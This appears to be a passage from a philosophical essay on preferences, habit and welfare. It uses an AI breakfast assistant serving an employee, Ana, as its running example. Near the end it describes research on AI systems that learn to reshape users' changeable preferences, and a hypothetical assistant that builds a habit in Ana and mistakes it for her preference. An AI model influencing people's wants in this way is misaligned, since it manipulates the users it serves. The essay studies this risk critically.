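Hausman doesn't believe that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making her better off, because people can have false beliefs and sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own interests. He thinks preferences are good evidence of welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, quote his list of distortions, which includes inertia, inattention and addiction. His best argument for the fruit is thus that Ana probably knows more than anyone else about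 what breakfast is good for her, and that she doesn't use that knowledge when she acts from habit.

But people may seldom make evaluations as complete as this. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) gives the example of someone making coffee while half asleep. She likes the taste of coffee more than that of tea, but would have made tea if she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. She has never compared having coffee with having tea on a morning when she has no meeting, isn't late and there is enough coffee left for her flatmate. Her choices may still be consistent and made for reasons.

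Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) concludes that economists should use "preference" to describe what people choose or would choose, whatever psychological process is responsible. The same model can describe choices that result from long deliberation and choices that result from habit. She accepts that economists must still consider people's mental states when describing their options. For example, if Ana believes the fruit has run out, she isn't choosing between pastry and fruit.

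This is a good defence of revealed preference as a tool for prediction and explanation, but it doesn't imply that the assistant should bring a pastry. Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the theory remains influential among economists despite decades of criticism from philosophers. Some of this disagreement may persist because economists need a word for what people do, while philosophers need one for what people want.

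Thoma's own account of welfare, in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), is based on the more basic aims behind a person's preferences. People often form a preference only when they have to choose, by working out which option serves those aims, and they can get this wrong by their own standards. Ana would make such a mistake if she chose fruit because she thought it was low in sugar and it came in syrup, so the assistant should find out why she wants the fruit.

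### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Infante and colleagues object to "preference purification", their term for correcting people's choices to recover the preferences they would have had without errors. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have given us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

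"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has unlimited knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and we can't find out what Joe "really" prefers by imagining him without his limitations.

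Another of their examples is close to Ana's situation. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what someone should eat next week, but we can't infer from that whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake. If Ana's answer also changed with the time of day, the assistant might have no single reflective preference to serve.

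The assistant can ask Ana at different times to check whether her preference is stable. If she says "fruit" before lunch, after lunch and when she is hungry, she has a stable preference that she sometimes acts against, and the assistant doesn't have to imagine what a more rational Ana would want. Thoma's paper on welfare helps to explain why this matters. If "latent" preferences are actual states of mind, every inconsistent choice would have to be weakness of will, which is implausible. If they are only what someone would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, someone who knew everything would not want to read, but ignorant people can still benefit from books. Ana's preference for fruit avoids both problems because she already has it and can say so.

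The objection is much stronger when a person has no stable preference. Suppose another colleague has a pastry habit and can't decide which breakfast is better. Correcting his "error" would mean inventing a preference for him. His habit is as reasonable a way to choose as any other, so the assistant might as well bring the pastry.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that they can, by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. We could then say that Ana's choice of pastries doesn't fit with her other attitudes without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside her would have chosen fruit. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach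 they criticise.

*The intentional stance and revealed preference* (Ross, 2025) connects the debate with the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this kind of view, we might attribute a preference for fruit to Ana because it makes sense of her behaviour as a whole, including what she says and what she does away from the counter. This also requires no second agent inside her, but it gives a clear answer only if most of her behaviour fits the same preference.

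### Desires that a person endorses

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed another way to decide which of a person's motives count as her own. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of those to act on. Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on one of his desires, but he has sided with his desire to refrain. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it.

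A habit needn't involve any desire, but we can still ask whether a person wants to have it. Ana would rather not have the habit of taking a pastry whenever she sees the counter. Her colleague might have just as strong a habit and be happy with it. Frankfurt's distinction gives the assistant a reason to treat them differently even if they behave identically.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. Ana could have a view about her wish to be rid of the habit, and another about that view. Bernheim and Rangel's point about choosing between choices has the same structure. Frankfurt later replied that the series can end when a person is wholehearted, meaning she has no remaining conflict about where she stands. That may be true of Ana and her breakfast, but many people who half regret a habit aren't wholehearted about either keeping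 or dropping it.

### Four hard cases

People sometimes build habits deliberately so that they won't have to rely on what they want at the time. Suppose Dina decided last year to run every morning at six. When the alarm rings, she would usually rather stay in bed, with u = −1 for running, but her habit adds 3 to the log odds. She runs on 88% of mornings, and without the habit she would run on 27%. If an assistant discounted her runs because she would rather be in bed at six, and switched off the alarm, it would defeat her plan. Her habit is good evidence of what she wants on reflection because she built it to get herself running even when she doesn't feel like it. That evidence could become outdated if, say, she was training for a race and has since withdrawn, so the assistant should ask whether she would still choose to build the habit today.

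Stated aims can mislead too. Ed says he wants to eat fruit, but only because everyone in his office says it. He has never thought about why, and he feels no regret after a pastry. Acting on his stated aim would mean acting on his colleagues' opinion. People learn most of their aims from others, though, and a shared aim can still be a person's own. This one would be Ed's if he considered the reasons for eating fruit and accepted them. Until he does, his enjoyment of pastries may be better evidence of his welfare than his stated aim, even if he eats them partly out of habit.

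Miriam has lost her faith but still lights candles every Friday evening. An experimenter who knew only the ritual's original purpose might conclude that it was now pure habit. But she says she would miss it, perhaps because she values the memory of her parents, the quiet, or a regular evening with her children. If so, she has kept the action and changed her reason for it. Her saying so isn't conclusive, since people can also miss a routine for a few weeks and then forget about it. But the ritual doesn't frustrate any other preference of hers, so an assistant has little reason to discourage it. The argument for discounting habit would fail here if it depended on judging an action only by the outcome that first led someone to adopt it.

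Finally, Femi prefers fruit to pastries but finds any change of routine distressing. If fruit is better for him by 0.5 each morning and the distress of switching is a single loss of 20, he will be better off after 40 mornings. If every unfamiliar breakfast brings a loss of 0.7 and he never gets used to it, he should keep eating pastries. An assistant that asked only which food he liked better would serve him badly, because his total evaluation has to include the change as well as the food.

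Bernheim and Rangel offer a useful way to think about what makes up that cost. They distinguish features of an experience, which stay the same when somebody else makes the decision, from features of choosing, which don't. If Femi dreads deciding what to eat, the cost disappears when the assistant orders for him, but it remains if an unfamiliar plate on his desk upsets him.

The same question affects how we should read the habit term in Ana's model. The fruit is better for her by 1 if none of her habit weight of 1.62 reflects a real burden, while the pastry is better by 0.62 if all of it does. The fruit is therefore better as long as less than about 62% of the habit weight is a burden she would still bear when the assistant delivers the fruit. We can't infer that share from her choices, but she may be able to say how much she would mind the change.

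### Preferences that change over time

So far Ana has had only one reflective preference, but she may want something different next year. Bernheim and Rangel show that, in a standard model of impatience, if we consider only plans that a person commits to all at once, the best plan is the one she would choose at the beginning. Later, she can no longer choose what she has already consumed, so her choices can't reveal how she would rank past consumption. The beginning gets its special status partly because this evidence is missing, not because people are wisest then. Missing evidence is a weak reason for an assistant to hold Ana to what she wanted on her first day.

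The problem is harder when the assistant can influence what an employee comes to want. Suppose a new employee prefers fruit by 1 and has no breakfast habit, so she would take a pastry on 27% of mornings. The assistant wrongly guesses that she prefers pastries and brings her one every day, which she eats. With the slow rate of habit change assumed earlier and a habit weight of 1.62, she would choose a pastry 60% of the time after 200 mornings. If the assistant then checked its original guess against her choices, the guess would seem to have been right, because the assistant would mistake the habit it had created for a preference she already had.

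In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this kind of problem with a person whose reward function can change and an AI system that can influence the change. They showed that training methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want. They compared eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for and found that each either left room for undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

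If the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever Ana wants for breakfast at the end of the year, it can succeed by getting her to like the cheapest pastry. If its goal is to satisfy what she wanted at the start, it will keep bringing fruit after she has sincerely come to prefer porridge. It could influence her only in ways she would approve of both before and after the change, but then it might never offer her an unfamiliar food that she would have learned to love. The choice is especially difficult if habit is modelled as an acquired taste, because her new preference would then be genuine even if the assistant had caused it.

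Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. They proposed that a system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A standard for a breakfast assistant might forbid it to build a habit in Ana without her knowledge and require it to keep both options easy to choose. That would prevent some of the worst outcomes without first settling which moment's preferences should count. But the assistant would still need to know whether she wanted fruit today, and people would still have to agree on the standard.

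How the assistant acts on Ana's preference also matters. Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that steering people by exploiting flaws in how they decide can reduce their control over their own choices, even when it benefits them. Hiding the pastries would raise this concern, but telling Ana about her habit and asking if she wants fruit delivered would not, because she could accept, refuse or change her mind later.
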